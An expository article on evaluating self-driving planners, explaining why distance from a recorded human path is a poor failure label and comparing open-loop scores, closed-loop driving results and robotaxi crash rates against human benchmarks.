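Labeling deviations from the human driver as failures also gives a predictor plenty of examples to learn from. A year of recordings might contain only a handful of crashes, but the team can set the deviation threshold low enough to produce as many examples as it wants.

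### From steering angles to distances

Most current planners output a path instead of a steering angle, so researchers now usually label a failure when the average displacement error (ADE) exceeds a limit, such as the two metres that Advani and colleagues used for VAD.

ADE compares the two cars' positions at the same moments, so the distance grows if the model's car is to the left or right of the human's, and also if it is ahead or behind. In one invented example, the human drives along an empty street at 50 km/h and the model plans the same path at about 45 km/h, which is 1.5 metres a second slower. In a second, the model matches the human's speed but plans to drive half a metre further to the right. The table gives the distance in metres at each of the six points.

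| Plan | 0.5 s | 1.0 s | 1.5 s | 2.0 s | 2.5 s | 3.0 s | ADE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 m/s slower | 0.75 | 1.50 | 2.25 | 3.00 | 3.75 | 4.50 | 2.6 |
| 0.5 m to the right | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.5 |

With a limit of two metres, the slower plan counts as a failure, although nobody would notice the difference on an empty street. The second plan counts as a success, but if the human was passing a row of parked cars with 40 centimetres to spare, it would steer the car into them. A plan that reached the same half-metre offset gradually over the three seconds would have an ADE of only 0.3 metres.

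In real data, timing seems to account for much of the error. Advani and colleagues found that 79.2% of VAD's plans were more than a metre ahead of or behind the human after three seconds, while 31.5% were more than a metre to one side. *ChairNav* (2026), a study of self-driving wheelchairs, reports sideways error separately because it determines whether the wheelchair stays on the pavement and clears obstacles.

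Measuring error separately along and across the road helps, but the second plan still fails. Xu and colleagues score plans by how close they are to the paths their raters marked, and allow four times as much error along the road as across it. At three seconds and normal town speeds, they allow 4 metres along the road and 1 metre across it. This tolerance would accept the invented plan with the half-metre offset and reject the one with the slower car, which is 4.5 metres behind. The right tolerance depends on where the parked cars are, which the distance between paths does not capture.

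### Several good actions, one recording

In the van example, passing and waiting were both reasonable, but the recording contained only one of them. Xu and colleagues make the same objection to ADE in general.

*Language2Drive* (2026), which tests whether driving models follow spoken-style instructions, measured the distance between two of the rated paths at each of 441 moments from Waymo's collection and found an average of 3.96 metres. If the human had taken one path and the model the other, the model would usually have failed a two-metre limit.

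The 3.96-metre figure probably overstates the gap between good paths. Waymo's raters had to include at least one path they considered appropriate, but they chose the other two to show different behaviour. Many of those scored below 6 out of 10, the minimum for a safe and feasible path, so some pairs compare a good path with a poor one. But where both paths are good, a label based on distance from one cannot show that the other is also good.

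A failure predictor trained to treat departure from the human driver as failure learns to predict failure wherever drivers have a choice, such as whether to enter a gap in traffic or pass a slow cyclist. These situations may well be harder than an empty road, but the predictor would be just as likely to flag a model that handles them perfectly and takes the other option.

### Equal distances with unequal danger

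Aich and colleagues describe a car on a motorway that could merge to the left or to the right. If the human stayed in the middle lane, both merges end one lane's width from the human path, so they have the same error. One may be safe while the other hits a car in the next lane.

Speed has a similar effect on Hecker and colleagues' thresholds, which count a 5° error as the same size of failure however fast the car is going. Their angles are those of the steering wheel, which in an ordinary car turns by about 15° for each degree at the tyres. If a car with 2.7 metres between its axles holds a 5° error for two seconds at 18 km/h, the error moves it about 11 centimetres sideways, ignoring tyre slip. At 72 km/h, the same error moves it about 1.7 metres, enough to put it in the next lane.

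Some evidence also links closeness to the human path with worse outcomes. In *Guiding End-to-End Driving Models with Endpoint-Constrained Trajectory Optimization*, Zhang, Golchoubian and colleagues (2026) found that, in simulated drives by one planner, plans from drives that ended in a collision lay a median of 1.2 metres from the human path, against 2.0 metres for plans from completed drives. One planner in one set of scenes proves little in general, but a good measure of danger should not be lower for the drives that ended in a collision.

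### When the human is wrong

The recorded driver may have made a mistake or broken a rule, and a distance label rewards the model for doing the same. Suppose a driver runs a red light at 10 metres per second, while the model plans to brake at 4 metres per second squared and stop. After three seconds, the model's car would be 17.5 metres behind the human's, and the ADE would be 7.5 metres. The distance label would count the lawful plan as a failure by a wide margin, while a plan to run the light exactly as the human did would have an error of zero.

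Guo, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When an Evaluation Rule Writes Training Labels*, counted how often the human drivers in NAVSIM's training scenes fail the benchmark's checks. The human scored zero on at least one check in 12,576 of the 103,288 scenes (12.2%). The human failed the lane-keeping check in 9,982 scenes, the traffic-light check in 2,156 and the driving-direction check in 876, with more than one failure in some scenes. A very few scenes included at-fault collisions, even though NAVSIM removes scenes with human scores below 0.8, which should have excluded every scene in which the human hit another road user.

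The human driver fails a check in one in eight of these scenes, but that doesn't always mean bad driving. The lane-keeping check fails any car that stays more than half a metre from the centre of its route for about two seconds, which happens to anyone passing a line of parked vans. Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues, who designed the extended NAVSIM score, attribute such human violations to annotation errors and to justified manoeuvres, such as briefly using the opposite lane to get round an obstacle (*Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving*, 2025). Where the annotation is wrong, a distance label is better than the rule check because it doesn't use the map. The distance label is wrong in the remaining scenes, where the human really did break the rule, and it doesn't distinguish them from the scenes with wrong annotations.

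One answer is to check directly whether the plan obeys the traffic light. *RedLight-VLA* (2026), which calls displacement metrics "weakly diagnostic", adds two rates for recorded drives: how often the plan overshoots the stop line at a red light and how often it stops at a green one. Both can be computed from what the car's perception software already reports about lights and stop lines. A model that stops at a red light then gets credit for stopping even if the human driver ran the light.

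### When the model does not know the route

A driving model without a route cannot determine which way the human driver intended to go at an intersection. Hecker and colleagues found that their model was more likely to fail at intersections, and they acknowledge that this was largely because it had no route planning. If the model goes straight on while the human turns right, the two differ sharply, but the model has made no driving error. It lacked the route, which any real car would get from its navigation system.

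The failure predictor then learns to recognise junctions. Its alarms will match the labels, but most of them will puzzle a driver who has set a destination. Supplying the route fixes this. The team named that as its next step, and most planners since then receive at least a command to go left, right or straight on.

Supplying the command does not remove the pattern entirely. One of Advani and colleagues' labels marks a failure when the planned heading differs from the human's by more than 10°, which is rare on straight roads and common in turns. As a result, a predictor given only the command reached an AUROC of 0.795, compared with 0.5 for guessing. AUROC is the probability that the predictor ranks a randomly chosen failure above a randomly chosen success. A predictor can therefore score well by learning only that turns are harder.

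Turns are indeed harder than straight road. *LaWanle* (Gao, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested seven driving models on 269 turns in three simulators that rebuild real streets from recordings. In one simulator, four of the models passed between 33% and 56% of the turns but between 87% and 91% of equally long stretches of straight road. A predictor that treats every junction as hazardous would have been right fairly often, but it would not have separated the turns the car was going to fail from those it was going to pass. Gao and colleagues found that the same model often passes a turn from one starting position and fails it from another.

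### Small errors that grow

A small deviation may be the start of a crash, even though a large one may be harmless. The earlier example assumed that the car drifted towards the kerb at a constant rate, but in practice the drift can speed up. A model that learns by imitation is trained only on the views that human drivers had. Once the car drifts slightly off the human path, the model gets slightly unfamiliar images and plans a little worse, so the car drifts further. Researchers call this compounding error.

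Gao and colleagues measured departure from the human path inside junctions for a model named garage. They checked whether the point two seconds ahead on the model's plan lay within a one-metre corridor around the human path. When they placed the car where the human had been, 2% to 3% of the plans left the corridor. When the same model drove by itself, 12% did, and the difference came from the positions its own driving had put it in.

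They also tested how small a harmful error can be. On turns that a model normally passes, they rotated the car on the spot by 4° as it entered the junction. When they rotated it towards each model's weaker side, garage failed 3 of 17 turns, Gao and colleagues' own model 5 of 27, and a third model, WA-JEPA, 14 of 44. Moving the car five centimetres sideways caused one failure in 176 runs. A metric that measures position would barely change at the moment of the rotation.

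Gao and colleagues also ran the reverse experiment, which is more informative for a failure label. In turns the models had failed, they rotated each plan slightly to cancel the car's heading error before the car carried it out. The median correction was 0.7° in one simulator and 1.8° in another. These corrections rescued 7 of 10 failed turns for garage, 9 of 19 for their own model and 20 of 42 for three models in the second simulator. Rotating the plans by the same angles in a random direction rescued 0, 2 and 1 turns respectively, so the improvement did not come just from disturbing the plan.

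These corrections barely move the planned path. For a car turning at 5 metres a second, rotating a three-second plan by 1.8° moves its six points by less than 0.3 metres on average, and a 0.7° rotation moves them by about 0.1 metres. Neither rotation would exceed a two-metre limit, or any limit that a team could use without marking most ordinary driving as failure. The errors cause a failed turn because they recur in every plan, several times a second, and the car never gets back on course.

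Computing the average displacement error (ADE) during a closed-loop drive does not solve this, because the recording stops being a fixed reference once the car's drive diverges from it. A car that leaves a traffic light two seconds late stays behind the recorded human for the rest of the trip, however well it drives. *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026) therefore treats ADE in closed-loop tests as a measure of similarity to the human, not of accuracy.

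### Mostly uneventful driving

Most recorded driving consists of following a lane or waiting. Aich and colleagues describe real-world datasets as almost entirely uneventful, with few turns, merges, abrupt pedestrian crossings or near-collisions. Xu and colleagues searched 6.4 million miles of driving for unusual situations, such as debris on the road or a cyclist losing control. Automatic rules picked out 0.1% of the distance, and human reviewers kept about 30% of that, or 0.03% of the total.

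An average over such data barely reflects the rare part. If a model's ADE is 0.5 metres in ordinary driving and 5 metres in the unusual 0.03%, its overall ADE is 0.501 metres. A second model that handled the unusual scenes as well as the ordinary ones would score 0.500, a difference too small to identify it as the safer model. Hecker and colleagues' average steering error of 3.66° also doesn't show whether the model was slightly wrong everywhere or badly wrong in a few places.

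Labelling each frame separately avoids the averaging, because a large error in a rare scene still gets its own mark. But the predictor learns from all the marked frames together. If most of them come from ordinary driving, where the model braked a little later than the human or took a bend a little wider, the predictor will learn to recognise those situations. The few frames in which something was about to go wrong have little influence on the training.

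### The cost in false alarms and missed failures

An invented example shows how these faults combine. Suppose a team knows what would have happened in each of 1,000 scenes if the model had been driving. The model would have crashed or left the road in 20 scenes, and its plan deviates from the human path by more than the threshold in 100. Eight scenes are in both groups.

| | Real failure | No real failure | Total |
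|---|---|---|---|
| Large deviation | 8 | 92 | 100 |
| Small deviation | 12 | 888 | 900 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

Now suppose the team trains a failure predictor on the deviation label and it learns the label perfectly, raising an alarm in exactly the 100 scenes with a large deviation. Its precision and recall against that label are both 100%. Against real failures, its precision is 8%, because 8 of the 100 alarms precede one, and its recall is 40%, because it catches 8 of the 20. A better network or more training data cannot improve either figure, since the predictor already matches its label perfectly.

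Counting deviations as failures also exaggerates the safety gain in this example. If a human takes over in the 100 scenes with alarms, no large deviations remain, so the ratio that fits Hecker and colleagues' table becomes infinite. But 12 real failures remain. Handing over 10% of the scenes at regular intervals would have left 18, so the gain measured by real failures is 50%, which is worth having but far smaller than the gain measured by deviations.

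How useful the label is depends on the size of the overlap, and the figure of eight was made up for the example. If large deviations and real failures were unrelated, the overlap would be about two, and the alarms would be no better than chance. If it were 18, the label would catch nearly all the failures, but still with 82 false alarms. Cao et al. and Aich et al. both report that comparisons with closed-loop tests have found a weak relation between deviations and failures.

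### What large deviations are good for

Distance from the human driver's path is a fair measure of failure in scenes with only one acceptable action. If a child runs into the road and the human brakes hard, a plan that keeps its speed is both far from the human path and dangerous. A team could label departures as failures only where the human braked or swerved sharply, but it would then miss every case in which the model does something reckless on a quiet road.

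Hecker and colleagues also said that the thresholds could be tuned to the driving model and to legal requirements. Loosening them removes many trivial failures, such as a car driving 3 km/h slower than the human. But no single limit on displacement works for both of the invented plans. The limit has to be above 2.6 metres to accept the slower plan on the empty street, and 0.5 metres or less to catch the plan that hits the parked cars.

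A large deviation is better used to choose which scenes a person should review. In the example, the 100 flagged scenes contain 8 real failures, while 100 scenes picked at random would contain about 2. When the label is used this way, the 92 false alarms only take up some of the reviewer's time. The reviewer should also watch a random sample of the 900 unflagged scenes. A sample of 100 would contain one or two of the 12 missed failures on average, which is often enough to show that the label misses some but too few to estimate how many.

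## Testing the proxy against driving outcomes

The overlap of eight scenes in that example was invented, but several research groups have tried to measure how departure from a recorded drive relates to driving quality. They compute the average error of each of several driving models against recordings, then let each model drive and check whether the models with smaller errors drive better.

Most of them summarise the result as a correlation, a number from −1 to 1 that is 0 when two quantities have no linear relation. Pearson's correlation uses the quantities' values, while Spearman's, written ρ, uses only their rankings. A useful error measure should correlate negatively with driving quality, because a smaller error should mean better driving.

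### Steering errors in simulated towns

Codevilla, López and colleagues (2018), in *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models*, recorded 80 hours of driving in CARLA by a program that knew the exact position of every car and pedestrian. They trained a range of neural networks to copy the program's steering, then let each network steer through 25 trips in traffic while the program's rules still set the throttle and brake. Some trips were in a second town and in weather that the networks had not trained on.

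The error was only weakly related to driving quality. Two networks with the same error could drive very differently, and one with a very small error could drive terribly. The relation was weakest for images from a forward camera on the program's own path, the kind most researchers used to test their models. It was stronger for images from cameras turned to the side, probably because these images resemble the view from a car pointing the wrong way.

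Codevilla and colleagues also tried other ways of adding up the errors. Suppose two networks are each 1° off in ten frames at 10 metres a second, but one alternates between left and right while the other always errs to the left. Their average absolute errors are equal, but only the second car drifts off the road. Multiplying each signed error by the speed, adding the results, and then taking the absolute value gives 0 for the first car and 100 for the second.

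Another measure, thresholded relative error, is the share of frames in which the error exceeds a fixed fraction of the correct steering angle. If the fraction is 10%, a 1° error counts when the correct angle is 2°, as on a nearly straight road, but not when it is 20°, as in a bend. Codevilla and colleagues report that, compared with squared error, their proposed measures correlated more than 60% better with driving.

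### Learned and rule-based planners

nuPlan, a benchmark built from real driving, supports both open-loop and closed-loop tests. *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning* (2023) reports that a rule-based planner more than twenty years old beat every leading learned planner in the closed-loop test. A hybrid of rules and learning then won the 2023 nuPlan challenge against 24 other entries. Wang and colleagues add that the challenge's best open-loop entry drove poorly in closed loop.

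*Towards learning-based planning* (2024), the paper on the benchmark, describes the same reversal. Learned planners matched the recordings very well, but the Intelligent Driver Model, a simple car-following rule, had the highest closed-loop scores. The rule may have had an unfair advantage, because the simulated traffic followed a similar one.

Predicting other road users more accurately doesn't always produce better driving either. Bouzidi, Schlauch and colleagues (2025) found this in *Closing the Loop* when they connected several prediction models to planners. Versions with up to 86% fewer parameters sometimes matched or beat the full models. Driving quality also depended on whether predictions stayed consistent from one moment to the next, which an average error does not measure.

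### Scoring well without seeing the road

On nuScenes, a widely used collection of recorded drives, a model can score well without any view of the road. *Rethinking the Open-Loop Evaluation of End-to-End Autonomous Driving in nuScenes* (Zhai, Feng and colleagues, 2023) presents a small network, AD-MLP, that received the car's past path, velocity and similar data, but no camera images or laser scans. Its average displacement error was about 20% lower than that of planners that used such sensors.

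The shortcut works because a car usually keeps moving as it was. If the human drives straight on at 10.2 metres a second and the model predicts 10, the model is only 0.6 metres off after three seconds. About 75% of nuScenes is trivial straight driving, according to *iPad* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2025). *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?* (2023) found that existing planners needed the car's own motion as an input to their planning stage to match a network that used nothing else.

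A failure label based on displacement has the same weakness. On nuScenes, AD-MLP would probably receive fewer failure labels than camera-based planners, even though it cannot detect pedestrians.

The shortcut stops working on harder recordings. Of the eleven planners that Guo and colleagues list on Bench2Drive, AD-MLP had the largest displacement error (3.64 metres) and the lowest Driving Score (18.05), and it completed no routes successfully. In *DriveE2E* (2025), another closed-loop benchmark, AD-MLP again had the largest error and drove worst, with a success rate of 1%. *DriveE2E* concludes that open-loop tests still have some value if the scenes are complex enough.

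That value may not extend beyond extreme cases. Across Guo and colleagues' eleven planners, ρ between displacement error and Driving Score is −0.26, but it is −0.01 without AD-MLP, which does not perceive its surroundings. Displacement error is therefore useful for singling out AD-MLP but not for ranking the other ten. Several of the eleven are versions of the same planner, which further weakens the evidence. The recorded driver was a program both on Bench2Drive and in Codevilla and colleagues' study, so both comparisons measure distance from an expert program rather than from a person.

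### Weighting errors by uncertainty

Aich and colleagues repeated the comparison in harder conditions, on 36 CARLA routes averaging 1.5 kilometres, with models that controlled speed as well as steering. They made 82 variants of TransFuser by changing its sensors and image network, saving it at different stages of training, and switching off up to 30% of its units at random during tests.

They found weaker correlations than earlier work had. Thresholded relative error had a Pearson correlation of 0.56 with the Driving Score, and a measure based only on whether the model steers left, right or straight on had 0.22, with all correlations reported as absolute values. The best earlier measure reached about 0.61, and their own measure, uncertainty-weighted error, reached 0.69. The improvement of "over 13%" that they report is relative, and corresponds to an increase of 0.08 in the correlation.

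Uncertainty-weighted error gives more weight to frames where the model's output is more uncertain. Aich and colleagues ran each frame through the network several times, with different units switched off each time, and measured the variance u of the outputs. They multiplied each frame's error by u raised to a power γ and averaged the result over all frames. The final score is a weighted sum of several such averages. With γ = 1, an error of 0.2 contributes 0.002 in a frame where u is 0.01 and 0.018 where u is 0.09.

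The correlation rose to 0.80 when u was estimated from several models instead. Aich and colleagues also took u from a single model trained for 40 epochs (passes through the training data) and applied it to every variant. The correlation was then 0.73, slightly higher than with each variant's own uncertainty. The weights may therefore work mainly by emphasizing difficult scenes, which have little effect on an ordinary average because most driving is uneventful.

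The 0.69 correlation may be too high for two reasons. Aich and colleagues optimised the weights in the sum but do not report testing them on a separate set of models, so some of the gain may come from the fitting. Switching off units at test time also produces deliberately damaged models, which widen the range of both error and driving quality, and a wider range tends to raise a correlation. Even if the 0.69 is accurate, the measure accounts for just under half of the variation in Driving Score (0.69² = 0.48).

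The tests on small real vehicles gave mixed results. On short indoor courses with traffic lights and moving toys, the weighted error correlated best with all five driving measures. On a longer outdoor route with five turns and three pedestrians, the weighted error correlated best with success rate. The plain error in steering and throttle correlated better with the Driving Score on that route.

### Comparing published scores

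Aich and colleagues also tested the PDM Score in CARLA, where it correlated less strongly with driving than their own measure did. The PDM Score did much better in Wang and colleagues' comparison of published results, which covered eight planners with both a PDM Score on NAVSIM and a Driving Score on Bench2Drive. The planners' rankings on the two scores had a correlation (ρ) of 0.90. Of the PDM Score's components, progress correlated most strongly with the Driving Score (0.83), followed by staying on the road (0.71), time-to-collision (0.59) and avoiding at-fault collisions (0.45).

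For displacement error, Wang and colleagues used seven planners and print a ρ of −0.36. That figure does not follow from their own table. The squared differences between the two rankings add up to 64, so

ρ = 1 − (6 × 64) / (7 × 48) ≈ −0.14.

Leaving out TCP, the planner with the largest error and the lowest Driving Score, changes ρ to +0.37, which would mean that planners further from the recording drive better. With seven planners, ρ must be at least about 0.79 in absolute value to differ significantly from zero at the usual 5% level. Neither −0.36 nor −0.14 is close to that threshold, so the conclusion that displacement error is an unreliable guide still holds despite the mistake.

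The PDM Score's correlation of 0.90 differs from zero, but eight planners are too few to establish which part of the score matters most. The approximate 95% interval for the correlation is 0.3 to 0.97 for progress and −0.4 to 0.9 for collisions. The collision subscores range only from 97.8 to 99.5, which leaves little variation for measuring a correlation. Wang and colleagues found that multiplying the collision, road and progress subscores gives the same 0.90 as the full formula. Adding the road and progress subscores also gives 0.90.

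The result also depends on which published figures go into it. Wang and colleagues use a PDM Score of 89.3 for VADv2, from the VADv2 paper, while Guo and colleagues list a VADv2 configuration at 80.9. Using the lower figure reduces ρ from 0.90 to 0.60, which no longer differs reliably from zero. Wang and colleagues had a good reason to use 89.3, since the Driving Score came from the same paper. But they acknowledge that even scores from one paper may come from versions with different image networks or training data.

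### Why SafeDrive falls from third to fifth

Slow driving, which Wang and colleagues blame for SafeDrive's drop, is a doubtful explanation. SafeDrive beats VADv2 and Hydra-NeXt, the two planners that overtake it, on every subscore that varies between planners, including progress:

| Planner | No at-fault collision | On the road | Time-to-collision | Progress | Driving Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
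| SafeDrive | 99.5 | 99.0 | 97.2 | 84.3 | 66.8 |
| VADv2 | 98.3 | 97.4 | 95.7 | 82.3 | 76.2 |
| Hydra-NeXt | 98.1 | 97.7 | 94.6 | 81.8 | 73.9 |

No formula that rewards higher subscores could rank SafeDrive below them, as Wang and colleagues point out. The explanation must be something that NAVSIM's subscores do not capture.

One possible explanation is that only Bench2Drive simulates how other traffic reacts. A planner that keeps well clear of other cars scores highly in NAVSIM, but in Bench2Drive it may get stuck if it won't enter a tight gap. Small delays can also build up over a route. Wang and colleagues describe a planner that drives slightly too slowly, misses a green light, waits through the red and runs out of time. In a four-second test, its slowness would have lowered its progress score by only about 2%.

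SafeDrive's lower Driving Score may also be partly due to chance. It trails Hydra-NeXt by 7 points and VADv2 by 9, while the same model's score varies by about 5 points between runs. Another possibility is that SafeDrive was trained separately for each benchmark, as Guo and colleagues did with iPad, so that its two scores belong to networks with different weights. A list of SafeDrive's infractions and time-outs on each route would help to decide between these explanations. Without SafeDrive, the correlation for collisions rises from 0.45 to 0.67.

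### Checkpoints of one planner

To avoid mixing different planners, Guo and colleagues tested 20 checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training, from two versions of the planner iPad. In the text, they report the signs of the correlations but not the coefficients. Displacement error correlated negatively with closed-loop performance, so lower error tended to go with better driving, as it should. The combined score and progress correlated positively with closed-loop performance.

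Checkpoints whose plans scored better on collision and time-to-collision against recorded traffic tended to drive worse. Guo and colleagues suggest that this is because recorded traffic cannot react. Checkpoints with better comfort scores also tended to drive worse, probably because Bench2Drive has many emergencies that require hard braking.

Their progress score also partly measures imitation. It divides the distance the plan covers by the distance the expert program covered, and inverts the ratio if it exceeds 1. A plan that goes 25% further than the expert therefore scores 0.8, the same as one that falls 20% short. This score differs from NAVSIM's, so the two positive results for progress do not fully confirm each other.

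### Turns that pass on NAVSIM and fail in the simulator

Gao and colleagues found a much larger gap with LaWanle. On the turns in NAVSIM's recordings, the plans of four released models passed a strict test 86% to 95% of the time. When six released models drove the simulated turns themselves, they passed 36% on average under a looser rule, and the best passed 68%. The models' errors could accumulate only in the simulators.

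The table gives the PDM Score and the percentage of turns passed in each simulator for the six models with a published score, including Gao and colleagues' own.

| Model | PDM Score | AlpaSim | Odyssey | HUGSIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DrivoR | 93.7 | 13.2 | 37.8 | 54.3 |
| WA-JEPA | 91.7 | 8.9 | 33.3 | 68.1 |
| AutoVLA | 89.5 | 18.6 | 12.9 | 41.9 |
| garage | 88.6 | 54.2 | 40.6 | 51.3 |
| Gao and colleagues' model | 88.5 | 75.9 | 56.4 | 46.6 |
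| UniAD | 83.4 | 4.3 | 9.2 | 57.1 |

These figures give a ρ between the PDM Score and the pass rate of −0.09 on AlpaSim, 0.09 on Odyssey and 0.14 on HUGSIM. Six models are too few to rule out a moderate relation, and UniAD's PDM Score comes from a different checkpoint. Still, all three values are far below the 0.90 that Wang and colleagues found over almost the same range of PDM Scores.

Part of the difference may come from which benchmarks developers work on. Researchers who publish on both NAVSIM and Bench2Drive have a reason to improve their planners for both, so newer planners could score higher on both without one score predicting the other. Gao and colleagues found that familiarity with a simulator can make a large difference. Models whose developers had trained or reported on one of the three simulators passed 64% of turns in that simulator on average, and 36% in the other two.

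### When imitation and driving improve together

*Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues, 2025) provides the strongest evidence for open-loop tests. The team, from Waymo, trained a family of models with the same basic design on 447,000 hours of driving by safety drivers. Each model received five seconds of history and predicted the next 11 seconds for eight road users, which could include the self-driving car. As the team used more computing power for training, the open-loop loss fell and closed-loop driving in simulation improved.

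Wang and colleagues give the relation as a power law, in which the failure rate is

η(C) = aCᵇ + K,

where C is the computing power used for training, K is a floor that more computing does not remove, and b is negative. If b were −0.1, for example, ten times as much computing would cut the part above the floor by about 21%.

*What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (2026) found a similar pattern in another simulator. Imitation models trained on more scenes hit other vehicles and left the road less often, until the improvement levelled off at about 20,000 scenes. Models trained by reinforcement learning, which learn by trial and error, also improved with more scenes. More data can therefore improve driving even when a model is not trained to copy humans.

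*DriveHierarchy* (2026) tested 15 vision-language models, which process images and text, on questions about recorded scenes and then in 100 simulated closed-loop driving scenarios. Driving performance had a correlation of 0.664 with scores on questions about what is in the scene, 0.596 with scores on combining views and remembering earlier frames, and 0.418 with scores on predicting what happens next. With 15 models, the last correlation does not differ reliably from zero.

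The study also trained one model on the questions it had answered badly, without any closed-loop driving data, and its driving score rose from 0.9 to 8.0. But larger gains on the questions did not reliably bring larger gains in driving. Training on two memory tasks raised the average question score by 0.42 points and the driving score to 5.2, whereas training on one prediction task raised the question score by 7.12 points but the driving score only to 4.6. All these models drove very badly. The best of the original 15 scored 12.6, presumably out of 100, and more than half scored below 1.3. *DriveHierarchy* therefore supports open-loop tests of scene understanding, which measure something other than closeness to a human path.

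### How both findings can hold

Error and failures can decrease together within every family of models even if error poorly predicts which family drives best. In this invented example, planner A uses only cameras, while planner B also receives the car's recent motion and relies on it too much. The team trains each planner on three amounts of data.

| Training data | A: error | A: failure rate | B: error | B: failure rate |
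|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 1.0 m | 30% | 0.7 m | 50% |
| Medium | 0.9 m | 25% | 0.6 m | 45% |
| Large | 0.8 m | 20% | 0.5 m | 40% |

Among the models of each planner, the correlation between error and failure rate is 1. Across all six models, it is −0.63, so models closer to the human path tend to fail more often. More data lowers both error and failure rate for each planner, but the shortcut lowers B's error without making it drive well. Any design choice that affects imitation and driving differently could have the same effect.

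Baniodeh and colleagues' loss also differs from displacement error because it depends on how much probability the model gave to what each road user did. In the parked-van scene, a model that gives passing and waiting a 50% chance each has a loss of 0.69 (the negative natural logarithm of 0.5) whichever the human chooses. A model that gives waiting a 1% chance has a loss of 4.6 when the human waits. A model can therefore spread probability across several good actions without a large penalty, while displacement error penalises a single planned path for differing from the recorded one.

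Comparing only planners from the same family does not guarantee a reliable result, though. Aich and colleagues' 82 models were all variants of TransFuser, but the best earlier measure reached only 0.61. A team that wants to use displacement error to compare versions of its own planner should first test a sample of them in closed loop, and repeat the test when it changes the design. There is much less support for using the error to choose between planners from different developers.

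### From whole models to single moments

Nearly all the closed-loop results come from simulators, which only approximate real images, physics and the behaviour of other drivers. Aich and colleagues' small vehicles are the exception, but they never drove in ordinary traffic. A measure that predicts the Driving Score may therefore predict crashes on real roads better or worse than these studies suggest.

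Even a perfect correlation in these studies would not show that deviation from human driving is a good failure label. The studies compare each model's average deviation with its average driving outcome, but a failure predictor needs a correct label for each moment. Suppose three models deviate strongly from the human in 10%, 20% and 30% of moments, and have real failures in 2%, 4% and 6%. The two rates are perfectly correlated across the models. But if each model's deviations and failures occur independently of each other, only 2% of the first model's large deviations are failures, the same as its failure rate across all moments. A predictor that detected those deviations perfectly would warn of failures no better than random alarms.

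## Using a human standard without demanding imitation

Departure from a recorded path is a poor measure of failure, but human driving can still be the standard. A regulator can require a car to crash no more often than people do, or to take as much care as a good driver, without requiring it to follow anyone's path. In the parked-van scene, a car that passes safely and a car that waits both meet such a standard.

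### Crash rates against human benchmarks

The most direct comparison is between crash rates per mile. If human drivers in a city have four injury crashes per million miles and a driverless fleet has one, the fleet's rate is 75% lower, whatever paths its cars took. In the general definition, the situation I is now millions of miles of driving, V is the crash rate, and θ is the human rate.

The main difficulty is finding the right human crash rate for comparison, because robotaxis drive mainly in dense cities and often late at night. In *Do time of day and day of week matter*, Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues combined state crash and mileage records for 2023 with detailed traffic counts for the counties around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin. Between midnight and 4 a.m. at weekends, human drivers crashed 2.67 to 6.23 times as often per mile as they did on average. After weighting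 the human rates by where and when Waymo's cars had driven, the researchers estimated that people driving under those conditions would have crashed 1.41 to 1.71 times as often as the general population.

This weighting has a large effect on the result. If the factor is 1.5, an 82% reduction against the matched benchmark is only a 73% reduction against the unmatched one. The matched figure is fairer because the cars did drive in riskier conditions. Waymo conducted the study itself, but its *Not All Miles are Equal* (2026) reports that the journal *Traffic Injury Prevention* accepted the study after peer review.

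Robotaxi companies have had to report even trivial contacts to the US federal government, while people leave more than half of their crashes unreported. Researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which US insurers fund, therefore read the written accounts of 736 crashes involving highly automated vehicles and judged whether a reasonable person in an ordinary car would have told the police about each one (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026, *Rise of the machines*, not yet peer-reviewed). They judged that such a person would have reported only 22% of the crashes, even counting the doubtful cases.

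| Source | Driverless miles | Crashes counted | Waymo's rate against the human rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scanlon and colleagues | 127 million | any injury | 82% lower |
| | | any airbag deployed | 86% lower |
| | | serious or fatal injury | 90% lower |
| Teoh and colleagues | about 50 million | reportable to police | 68% lower |

The last row is based on 64 crashes. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* reports reductions ranging from 76% in Phoenix to 35% in San Francisco, but in Austin, where the sample was small, Waymo's rate was 4% higher. For crashes with injuries, IIHS puts the overall reduction at 81%, almost the same as Scanlon and colleagues' figure. Much of the gap between 68% and 82% therefore seems to come from what counts as a crash.

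Correcting for unreported human crashes also affects the size of Waymo's advantage. On its website, Waymo gives a rate of 0.67 injury crashes per million miles up to June 2026, against a human benchmark of 3.77. The benchmark assumes that 32% of human injury crashes go unreported. Without that assumption it would be about 2.56, and Waymo's advantage would shrink from 82% to 74%. Both are large reductions, so the evidence that Waymo's cars have fewer injury crashes than human drivers doesn't depend on the correction.

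### What a net crash rate can hide

Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*, agree that automated vehicles should be at least as safe as human drivers but object to making net deaths the main test. Deaths are too rare to show early on whether a vehicle meets that standard. They put the US rate at about one death per 74 million miles, while robotaxi companies at the time claimed one to three million miles each.

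Waymo has since passed 271 million driverless miles. At the average US rate of one death per 74 million miles, that distance would produce between three and four deaths. This is enough to show that a fleet is several times as deadly as human drivers, but not that it is modestly safer. Distinguishing a 10% reduction from luck would take about 30 billion miles, over which 400 deaths would be expected, because chance alone can move a count of 400 by 40 in either direction.

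Injury crashes are more common than fatal ones, so a company can measure them sooner and try to estimate deaths from them. Koopman and Widen doubt that these estimates are reliable, because every car in the fleet runs the same software. A bad update or a power cut that disables traffic lights could cause many severe crashes at once, which a record of scattered minor crashes would not predict.

They also describe a "risk subsidy". Suppose a company adds automatic emergency braking to its cars, which makes them much safer, and then adds a self-driving system that makes them somewhat more dangerous. The cars may still crash less often than the average car on the road, which is older and lacks the braking system. The self-driving system then looks beneficial, although the same car would be safer with a person driving. Matching the human benchmark by place and time does not correct for this, because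 the cars still differ in age and equipment.

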